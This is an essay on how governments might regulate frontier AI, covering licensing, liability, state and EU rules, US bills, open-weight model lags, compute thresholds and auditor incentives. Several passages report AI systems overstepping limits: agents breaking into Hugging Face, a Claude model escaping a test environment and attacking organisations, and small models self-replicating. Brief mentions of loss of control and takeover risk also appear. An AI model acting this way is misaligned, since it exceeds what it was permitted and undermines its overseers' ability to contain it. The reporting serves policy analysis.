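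Shavell's conditions support acting before harm occurs, though not necessarily through licensing. Licensing also requires a test that detects dangerous models before release and an agency that can judge the results. Suppose that 10 of 500 models are dangerous, and that a test catches eight of them but wrongly flags a tenth of the harmless ones. The agency would refuse 57 models, 49 of them harmless. Those refusals might be justified if each dangerous model could help start an epidemic, but clearly not if the danger were invented legal citations.

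The choice also depends on how easily a developer can undo a release. A developer can withdraw a closed model within hours, so an authority with the power to stop models may do almost as well as one that licenses them. An open-weight model can't be recalled, so only a check before release comes in time.

### Medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors

Supporters of licensing often point to industries that already need permission. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined the comparison with medicines, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. They call a system "approval regulation" if a company has to run experiments and the government's licence depends at least partly on the results.

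An American company that wants to test a new drug on people must first apply to the FDA, and it can start after 30 days unless the agency objects. It then runs trials, usually in three phases, and applies for permission to sell the drug. A standard review takes about ten months. The FDA can refuse, require more studies after approval, or withdraw the drug later. The trials are informative because they measure benefit and harm in the kind of patients who will take the drug. The nearest equivalent for AI is the laboratory trial by Active Site, but developers had replaced the models it tested before the results came out.

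Aircraft makers need separate approvals for the design, the factory and each finished aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration doesn't have the staff to check everything, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. In 2017 it certified the Boeing 737 MAX without fully understanding part of the aircraft's flight-control software. Two crashes then killed 346 people, and the agency grounded the aircraft for 20 months. Its approval had depended on what Boeing told it, and the agency still needed the power to ground an aircraft it had already approved.

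Nuclear power is the clearest example of why liability is not always enough. American law requires about $500 million of insurance for each reactor site, and a shared industry fund brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Japan's government puts the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. No utility could pay that, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses American reactors in advance. It also stations its own inspectors at every operating plant.

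Like nuclear power, frontier AI involves few companies and enormous investments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), which proposed preventive regulation of the most advanced systems, counted five to ten frontier AI companies in the United States, few enough that an agency could get to know each of them well.

Carpenter and Ezell nonetheless found several reasons why simply copying drug approval would suit AI badly. The product is hard to define because a developer can keep changing a model after release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview without renaming it. Officials can't put reliable probabilities on many of the harms, whereas engineers have decades of data on how often a reactor's pumps fail. A drug mostly endangers the person who takes it, but a model can help one person harm thousands of others. Often one company trains a model, another adapts it, and a third connects it to, say, a bank's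 computers. Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval, and thought that experience with other AI rules, along with better tests, could help solve these problems.

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, gives an idea of how far a full licensing scheme would reach. It proposes that an independent American agency issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need one to train a model using more than 10²⁵ operations, and would have to show how they could shut it down. Data centres and cloud companies would need one if their machines could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would also need one, although applications similar to existing ones would be approved automatically.

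The data centre licence would cover many fairly ordinary buildings. About a hundred of the leading AI chips of 2023 reach its threshold of 10¹⁷ operations a second on paper, and at that speed a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes a little over three years. ControlAI sets the threshold this low to stop developers from using large amounts of computing power without supervision. Its agency would also forbid any AI that surpasses people in general tasks, however safe its developer believed it to be. No test of a particular model could settle whether to adopt that ban, because it is a decision about what anyone should build.

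### Rules already in force

Liability needs no new agency, because American courts can already make a company pay for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care, and can sometimes order it to stop what it is doing. California and New York have added disclosure requirements.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require disclosure from developers but don't let officials stop a release. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety plan and a report on each new frontier model. It must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The RAISE Act allows 72 hours for incident reports and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

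SB 53's $1 million fine means little to a company with billions in revenue. The published plan probably matters more, because employees, customers and journalists can compare it with what the company does. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and employees are the most likely to notice if the company doesn't follow its plan.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, finds that the strictest state proposals failed while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. For example, the version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban.

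One weakness of disclosure is that a company can publish a good plan and ignore it. Illinois's SB 315 addresses this by requiring independent audits. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, a column for privacy professionals, calls this requirement the main difference between the Illinois bill and the laws in California and New York. An auditor can catch a company breaking its own plan, but if the auditor checks only compliance, a company with an undemanding plan will pass easily.

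The European Union has the strongest monitoring powers. A developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ training operations, and must then assess and reduce the model's systemic risks and report serious incidents. The developer doesn't need permission to launch. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

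The first major test of these powers may come from the agent incidents of summer 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. Officially, the Commission has only asked both companies for information and is assessing their replies.

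The Commission may lack the authority. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, so some legal experts doubt that the Act applies. Bloomberg's sources think the companies may still have failed in their duty to assess risks during internal research. If the Act does not apply, the EU can recall a model from the market but can do little about a dangerous experiment before the model's release.

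### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would combine disclosure, audits and a power to stop models in one federal law. According to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, the sponsors want to replace a patchwork of state laws with one national standard and to leave small companies alone. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, also cited the escape from OpenAI's test environment, which had become public that week.

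The section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan sets out duties that grow with a developer's size. The sums cover the preceding 36 months.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents |
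| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register, publish and follow a safety plan, pay for a yearly outside audit, and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to assess the company continuously |

Under this system, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license only the verifiers, and a developer could train and release a model without asking anyone's permission. Verifiers could see their clients' unredacted records at any time. Developers would choose their own verifiers, which would give verifiers a commercial reason to be lenient, but a verifier that approved everything could lose its licence and, with it, its whole business. Congress would also receive a yearly report on how independent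 the verifiers were.

If a verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can extend it only by making a new finding. A provisional order followed by one final order would last 135 days, and by then a comparable open-weight model might be available to download.

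Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, or $900 million over the life of a single final order, and wilful violations would be crimes. These fines are far larger than California's $1 million.

The power to suspend models is a change from the discussion draft the sponsors published in June. Zweifel-Keegan noted that the draft relied on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto over releases. The bill introduced in July adds this emergency power but still gives no agency a general veto.

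Companies would get two protections in return. States could no longer impose their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports, though they could still regulate how people use AI and protect children. The emergency section would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so another agency could not do so under an older law with fewer protections. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants Congress to create a temporary power of this kind with clear limits. It fears what it calls the Trump administration's "de facto AI model licensing system", in which a president decides without such limits.

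### Who should be able to block a model

In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that government should be able to "block or deter" the deployment of models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm, but it warned against overly broad powers. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that would have made it quite difficult to block a model.

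Under the procedure described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for an order and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on roughly the scale in California's law. No other agency could suspend a model. Outside evaluators would register with the department and report imminent risks within 72 hours, as under the FRONTIER Act. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

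The sharpest criticism concerned the court's role. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that nothing required the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. He also thought the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model, because it restricted what state courts and legislatures could do.

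The evaluators also drew criticism because they could certify themselves and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. David Sacks, a White House adviser, complained that the draft covered too many companies. Its threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to his post, reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

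Involving a judge has some merit, because a government that can suspend a model in a day can use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Hashim himself attributes the draft to Anthropic's experience of a "capricious executive branch". In his view, the draft also dealt with security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act. But a judge has no laboratory to test disputed claims about virology, and if the model stays in use while the judge decides them from scratch, the public bears most of the risk of delay. A better compromise might be to let officials act first and require a judge to confirm the order within days.

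After a few days of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

The Senate had been working on its own bill since at least September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the bill would give developers a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had not published a text and were still arguing over how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests.

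Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have gone furthest towards prior approval. In September 2023, four months after Hawley had spoken against a new agency, they published a framework for an independent body that would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. In September 2025 they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which the Department of Energy would test advanced models. A developer that deployed one without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill doesn't set a pass mark, so a developer that did badly in the tests could still release its model. The department would use what it learned to propose a permanent system to Congress.

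| Proposal | Who decides | What happens to the model in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce, with a hearing and court review afterwards | The Secretary can suspend it immediately |
| Anthropic's October draft | A federal judge, after a petition from the Commerce Department | It stays available unless the judge orders otherwise |
| Senate draft of September | The government, with a right to challenge the decision in court | Not settled |
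| Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill | Nobody has to find a danger, because the developer must take part in tests first | It stays off the market until the developer complies |

A compulsory test can still matter when the agency running it cannot block a release, provided it has enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, to evaluate each frontier model before release. The centre could not block a model, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so the requirement's strength would depend on the centre's staff and equipment. The paper also questions building a private industry of assessors from nothing, because with about five frontier developers to check, government testers might be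 quicker and more independent. The same argument applies to the FRONTIER Act's verifiers.

### The position in December 2026

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. The main federal arrangement was the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had signed at the end of September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises it as promises on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

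The Accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the companies and the administration agreed on in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

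The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Still, the Accord gets auditors into all six companies sooner than a new law could, and their experience would help whoever writes one. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

On 30 November Dario Amodei went well beyond both the Accord and Anthropic's October draft. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation:

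- Developers would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before its developer could use it to improve later models.
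- The government would pace the frontier by blocking models that reach set levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The evaluators resemble the inspectors at a nuclear plant. The power to block would extend to training and internal use. Amodei says this would follow "a well-defined administrative process" and does not mention petitioning a judge. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) describes the combination of testing and ability thresholds as close to a licence to train. It differs from ControlAI's licence because the government would step in at a threshold instead of requiring a permit for every large training run.

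Amodei's position on state law has also changed since the October draft. He now wants federal law to be mainly a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and supports that passage and another on liability, in which Amodei argues that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that lawsuits alone won't make AI safe. This position answers Shavell's problem quite well, because regulation can deal with the disasters that a developer could never pay for, and liability still gives developers a reason to be careful where a rule is out of date or too weak.

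People who want faster action found the proposals too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the risk assessments, tests and embedded evaluators, and accepts a government power to block models despite expecting bitter arguments over individual decisions. But Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of only about two months, though the forecast is very uncertain. Lifland would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research, pause that research as soon as possible, and seek an international agreement to slow down. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first.

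Anthropic has also begun a voluntary 14-day wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate, but Lifland sees value in practising the technique even though the delay is small.

Others thought Amodei was asking for too much. Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). OpenAI's leaders published an essay the same day, calling for limits on AI capabilities that would rise only as companies proved their safeguards. Parekh observes that they proposed no government role or means of enforcement. Such limits would depend on every leading company choosing to respect them, including any that was falling behind.

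Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects many members to want heavy regulation but points out that President Trump can veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Londono hopes this will produce a light-touch law, but it could equally produce no law and leave the states and the EU to set the rules.

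### The lightest rule for each danger

A government that wants to restrict developers as little as possible can start with liability and move to a stricter rule only where a lighter one would clearly fail. The table applies that approach to the dangers that governments and companies have named. Biological weapons appear twice because a power to stop a model is useful only while its developer still controls it. For open-weight models, the table lists a licence, which depends on tests that can identify a dangerous model. The evidence so far is too weak to say exactly where the threshold should be.

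| Danger | Lightest rule that could address it | Why a lighter rule would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Factual fabrication | Liability and consumer protection law, with incident reports for general chatbots | People who follow bad medical advice may never learn what harmed them, so they won't sue |
| Biological weapons, closed models | Outside tests before release, and an authority that can stop a model | No developer could compensate the victims of an epidemic |
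| Biological weapons, open-weight models | Prior permission to publish the weights of models above a set level of ability | Nobody can recall published weights |
| Chemical and nuclear weapons | Confidential tests by government laboratories, and an authority that can stop a model | Outside auditors lack the secret knowledge needed to check some answers |
| Cyberattacks | Incident reports, and a fixed period of early access for defenders before general release | Disclosure warns defenders but doesn't help them find and repair flaws |
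| Self-replication | Regular tests of the whole process, with published results | Leading companies no longer make it a condition of release, so they could stop measuring it |
| Loss of control | Incident reports, containment standards and inspections that cover internal use, with a power to pause it | Outsiders may not know that a test is under way, and a check at release comes too late |

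## Checking whether oversight would reduce the risk

Even a rule well matched to a risk can fail to reduce it. A licence requirement might bind every American developer and still prevent very little harm, because an attacker could download a similar model from China or because the tests required for the licence miss the relevant dangers. An agency can look for signs of these failures.

| How the rule fails | Sign of it | Possible remedy |
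|---|---|---|
| Capable models fall below the threshold | Models outside the rule do about as well on tests of dangerous abilities as models inside it | Use computing power only to decide which models to test first, and review the threshold every year |
| Open-weight or foreign models replace the restricted ones | Free equivalents appear within months | Test models before anyone publishes their weights, and use the delay to strengthen other defences |
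| Tests miss the danger | Incidents involve abilities that testers had not found | Keep testing after release, and require safeguards when results are unclear |
| Evaluators are too lenient | Companies change evaluators after a bad result, or many results fall just inside the limit | Assign evaluators at random, pay them from a common fund and recheck some of their work |
| The rule shuts out competitors | Small developers leave the market or sell themselves to large ones | Exempt small developers, and make costs rise with size |

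### What a computing threshold catches

Laws that use computing power count training operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. The EU's strictest duties begin at 10²⁵ operations and the FRONTIER Act's duties at 10²⁶, ten times as many. A common rule of thumb gives a model's approximate total:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used at a time × tokens of training text

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), so a very large model can take fairly few operations to train. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the EU threshold. One that uses 500 billion parameters per token and trains on 35 trillion tokens would just pass the American threshold.

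Officials like this measure partly because more computing power has usually produced more capable models. It also exempts almost everyone who can't spend many millions of dollars on training.

Capable models can fall below the EU's compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek then trained it further to make R1. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that R1 was only 130 days behind the best closed models when its weights came out.

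Training also gets cheaper. In a 2023 essay, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that the cost of training an image recognition program to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. If the number of operations needed to train a language model fell at the same rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over four years. If efficiency doubled every eight months, the same drop would take a little over two years.

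Distillation can reduce the cost much further. A developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers, which gives it some of the stronger model's abilities without repeating that model's training. The computing power another company used to train the stronger model doesn't normally count towards the new model's total. In October 2026, Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distil its Claude models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract, and tightened the separation between its models.

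Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, may copy some abilities better than others. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was far behind the leading American models at writing exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* mentions distillation as a possible explanation. That would make sense, because a closed model with good filters rarely outputs exploits for another model to learn from. If this is right, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open ones.

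Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, object to regulating the model itself. The same model can write children's stories, draft contracts and screen job applicants, and regulators can learn almost nothing about the risks of any of these uses from the amount of computing used to train it. They think rules about the model tend to be broad but shallow, and would rather regulate uses and their effects. Brookings, a think tank, made a related objection to Altman's 2023 proposal, calling licensing insufficient, especially if it covered only the most powerful models.

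Supporters only need the total to pick out which models to examine, though, because tests can then measure the danger. For the models it misses, a law could add a second trigger based on ability, so that a small model that matched a covered one on agreed tests would face the same duties. But somebody would have to test the small model first. Lowering the threshold instead would avoid this, but Kapoor and Narayanan warned that keeping up with falling costs would require ever more surveillance of data centres and an unprecedented level of international cooperation.

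### How long a free equivalent takes to arrive

Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. An American licensing agency can't order their developers to wait, so how much a rule achieves depends partly on how far these models trail the closed ones.

Several groups have measured this lag by finding the earliest closed model that scored about as well as a given open one. Raschka used a general index of ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, gives results from an Epoch AI index of cyber skills, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) also reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

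| Ability | Open-weight model | How far behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 64 days at its release on 4 November 2026 | Raschka |
| General | Amazon Ergo (American) | 175 days at its release on 1 December 2026 | Raschka |
| General | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | About six months at its release in June 2026 | CAISI |
| Cyber | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | About four months at its release in June 2026 | CAISI |
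| Cyber | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | Six to seven months in October 2026 | Barry |

The general lag was longer than the cyber lag in June and much shorter by November. These tests differ too much to establish a trend, but in all of them the best open-weight models were two to seven months behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. All these figures compare models by public release date, and companies may have had stronger ones privately for some time.

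The lag before foreign developers match American models limits how much harm a national rule can prevent. Suppose an American rule stops 90% of the misuse of a new ability while only American closed models have it, and none after a foreign developer publishes an equivalent model. If people try to misuse the ability at a steady rate for two years and the lag is six months, the rule prevents 22.5% of the misuse. With a lag of two months, it prevents 7.5%. Both figures are well below the 50% used in the earlier estimates of expected harm.

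A rule could do better than this if other people used the delay well. Six months is enough to repair many software flaws, and governments could use the time to tighten checks on DNA suppliers. Later misuse would then do less harm. The rule could also do worse, if users moved early to foreign models that were slightly weaker but had no filters.

Governments have few good ways to close the gap on their own. Amodei argues in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* that forbidding American companies to use Chinese models would solve nothing, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Trade sanctions could hurt the developers but wouldn't remove weights already on thousands of computers. As of October, the US government had not placed Chinese open-weight developers on its main list of restricted companies over distillation, according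 to Zhou.

An agreement with China would do more. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Beijing was apparently considering its own export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models, in July 2026. If both governments required the same tests before publication, the tests would cover most of the leading open-weight developers. But each government would have to trust the other's testers, and other countries could still choose not to require the tests.

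### Whether to restrict the release of weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor or withdraw the model, as AISI points out. The remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which people with the weights can often reverse easily. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from the European think tank CFG, describes research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for harmless purposes, and standard tests often failed to detect the change.

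Some developers build few safeguards into their models. The safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in its tests, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Kimi K3 also helped the British and American testers write exploits without refusing.

The case for stricter rules is easiest to make for biology. *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, an essay written soon after Claude Opus 4 came out in 2025, estimates that publishing the weights of models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than keeping the models behind good safeguards. The estimate starts from a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 (about 30 million deaths) and an added yearly risk of slightly more than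 one in a thousand. Those figures give a little over 30,000 deaths a year, so the total must also depend on rarer and worse events. The essay calls its estimate quite uncertain, and the figure is about eight times Righetti's for a similar future.

Even so, the essay advises people who worry most about loss of control not to campaign against such releases. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies study and alter powerful models, and they show the public what AI can do. According to the essay, if that research made a later AI takeover even slightly less likely, it could save more people than the releases killed. One reader replied that safety researchers had hardly used DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If that is still true, a rule covering only the largest models would preserve most of the research benefit.

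The essay also predicts that open release will become harmful once models can speed up AI research considerably or can replicate and adapt by themselves. In Palisade Research's 2026 tests, small Qwen models copied themselves between servers. The models had instructions and the servers were weakly defended, so the tests don't clearly show that models can replicate and adapt by themselves, but models are much closer to doing so than they were when the essay appeared.

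Open-weight models have large benefits whatever one believes about AI takeover. Hospitals and companies can run them without sending their data to anyone, and the developer can't change or withdraw a version they rely on. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers whose phones diagnose cassava diseases without a signal. Large companies rarely build for such uses. Open models are also often cheap, which helps attackers as well as everyone else. AISI estimated that one run of its network attack simulation cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

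Restrictions in one country could also lead users to switch to models from another. Many governments, universities and small companies can't afford to build a frontier model or depend on an expensive one, and Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would send them to Chinese models. Hedlin concludes that the United States should instead make safer open-weight models a national priority.

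Few people in this debate want to ban open-weight models. In July 2026 dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter asking the US government not to restrict open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls Anthropic the most prominent company not to sign, but in a statement that month Anthropic also opposed banning open-weight models as a category. It asked for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, because defences against a new virus could take years to build, while an attacker with a good enough model might need much less time. Tech Policy Press similarly called a ban "a terrible idea" but rejected the claim that open models should be exempt from rules on reducing risk.

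It seems fair to give closed and open-weight models the same tests, but the results should have different consequences. If testers are unsure about a closed model, its developer can release it with strong filters and watch what happens. A developer that publishes weights cannot recall them, so doubt about a severe danger is a better reason to wait. CFG proposes tiers of release on this principle, in which a developer opens a model further as evidence of its safety improves. Models that nobody suspects of dangerous abilities, including nearly all those now available, could remain exempt from permits.

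A rule for American developers alone could currently hold back Amazon's Ergo while Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on Raschka's index, is available to everyone. In terms of general ability, withholding Ergo would deny an attacker almost nothing. The argument would change if Ergo were better than Kimi at biology, or if it were the first open model with some dangerous skill, but only a test of that skill could show this.

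### Tests and the people who run them

The value of a licence depends on the test behind it, and Wang and colleagues explain why a general-purpose model is much harder to test than a program with one job. If a program predicts which borrowers will repay their loans, a tester can compare its predictions with actual repayments, try the full range of likely borrowers and have someone else repeat the work. A general model has no single correct result and no fixed set of users, so testers use sample questions to measure broad abilities that often have little to do with what people use the model for.

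Tests are also better at finding danger than at ruling it out, because a model that fails to help a novice with a dangerous task might have succeeded if the tester had prompted it better. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests "cannot show that it is safe". That month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. It expected that it might soon be unable to rule out the next threshold with its current methods.

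An agency that demanded proof of safety would therefore have to refuse every leading model or accept inadequate evidence as proof. It would do better to state in advance what evidence is enough. To make the standard more precise, Zhang suggests specifying the imagined attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time before the test. This stops testers from changing the question after they see the results, which is also why medical researchers register their plans before a trial. A written profile can't make the test more sensitive, but it lets outsiders see which kinds of attacker nobody tested for.

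The testers may have reasons to be lenient. AI companies already hire outside firms such as Deloitte Consulting and Nemesys Insights for biosecurity tests, according to *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025). No public evidence shows that these firms have softened their findings. But an evaluator has an incentive to avoid bad news when its client can hire someone else next year, and the client has an incentive to look for a more lenient evaluator.

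Evidence from another industry suggests that this incentive matters and that a regulator can weaken it. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution.

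The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose their verifiers, which looks like the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, although verifiers under the Act would risk losing their licences. Assigning verifiers at random would be harder for AI because few organisations can test frontier models, and some may have close ties to one developer. Having CAISI or AISI repeat a sample of the tests seems easier. But a model's skill at virology is harder to measure than a smokestack's emissions, so it might be harder to tell an honest auditor from a lenient one.

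Stanford HAI's brief also favours outside audits under government oversight, along with reports of harmful incidents, because they let officials check companies' claims without building a huge agency. Incident reports also help officials check the audits themselves. If an auditor keeps approving models that later cause harm, the agency can examine that auditor's methods first.

Rules can also hinder safety testing. American export law can treat showing controlled information about dangerous pathogens to a foreign colleague as an export, even when both people are in San Francisco. Approval can take a month or more, while companies try to finish their tests within weeks. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a company may respond by leaving out foreign experts or testing less. They propose clear guidance and a narrow exemption for genuine safety tests. They also see a benefit in the law, because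 a developer that could be liable when its model reveals such information to foreigners has a reason to check what the model can reveal.

### Who gains from a licensing system

Kapoor and Narayanan argued in a 2023 essay that licensing would not only be hard to enforce but would also make some risks worse by concentrating the industry in a few companies. If thousands of applications rely on the same model, one security flaw exposes them all. If every employer uses the same tool to screen applicants, a person it misjudges may be rejected everywhere. The remaining companies would also have more influence over acceptable speech, public opinion and the laws that govern them.

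The two parts of this case conflict, because a licensing rule that anyone can ignore won't protect the largest companies from competition. Both could still be partly true, since a start-up with investors and an office would obey the rule while a criminal group wouldn't. That would be the worst combination, because the rule would reduce competition and add little safety.

Events since 2023 have supported part of the essay's argument and weakened the rest. The essay estimated that Falcon, one of the best open models of the time, cost less than $1 million to train, and argued that any given level of ability would keep getting cheaper. The short lags of 2026 show that it did. But staying at the frontier became far more expensive, and the leading American developers remained few even without a general licensing system. The cost of computing power was enough to concentrate the market, though licensing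 might concentrate it further.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want more work on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand misuse and failures, which they call the most neglected defence. They also accept that slowing change can buy valuable time, which gives them some common ground with people who want a temporary restriction on one dangerous ability, though the essay doesn't endorse such a rule.

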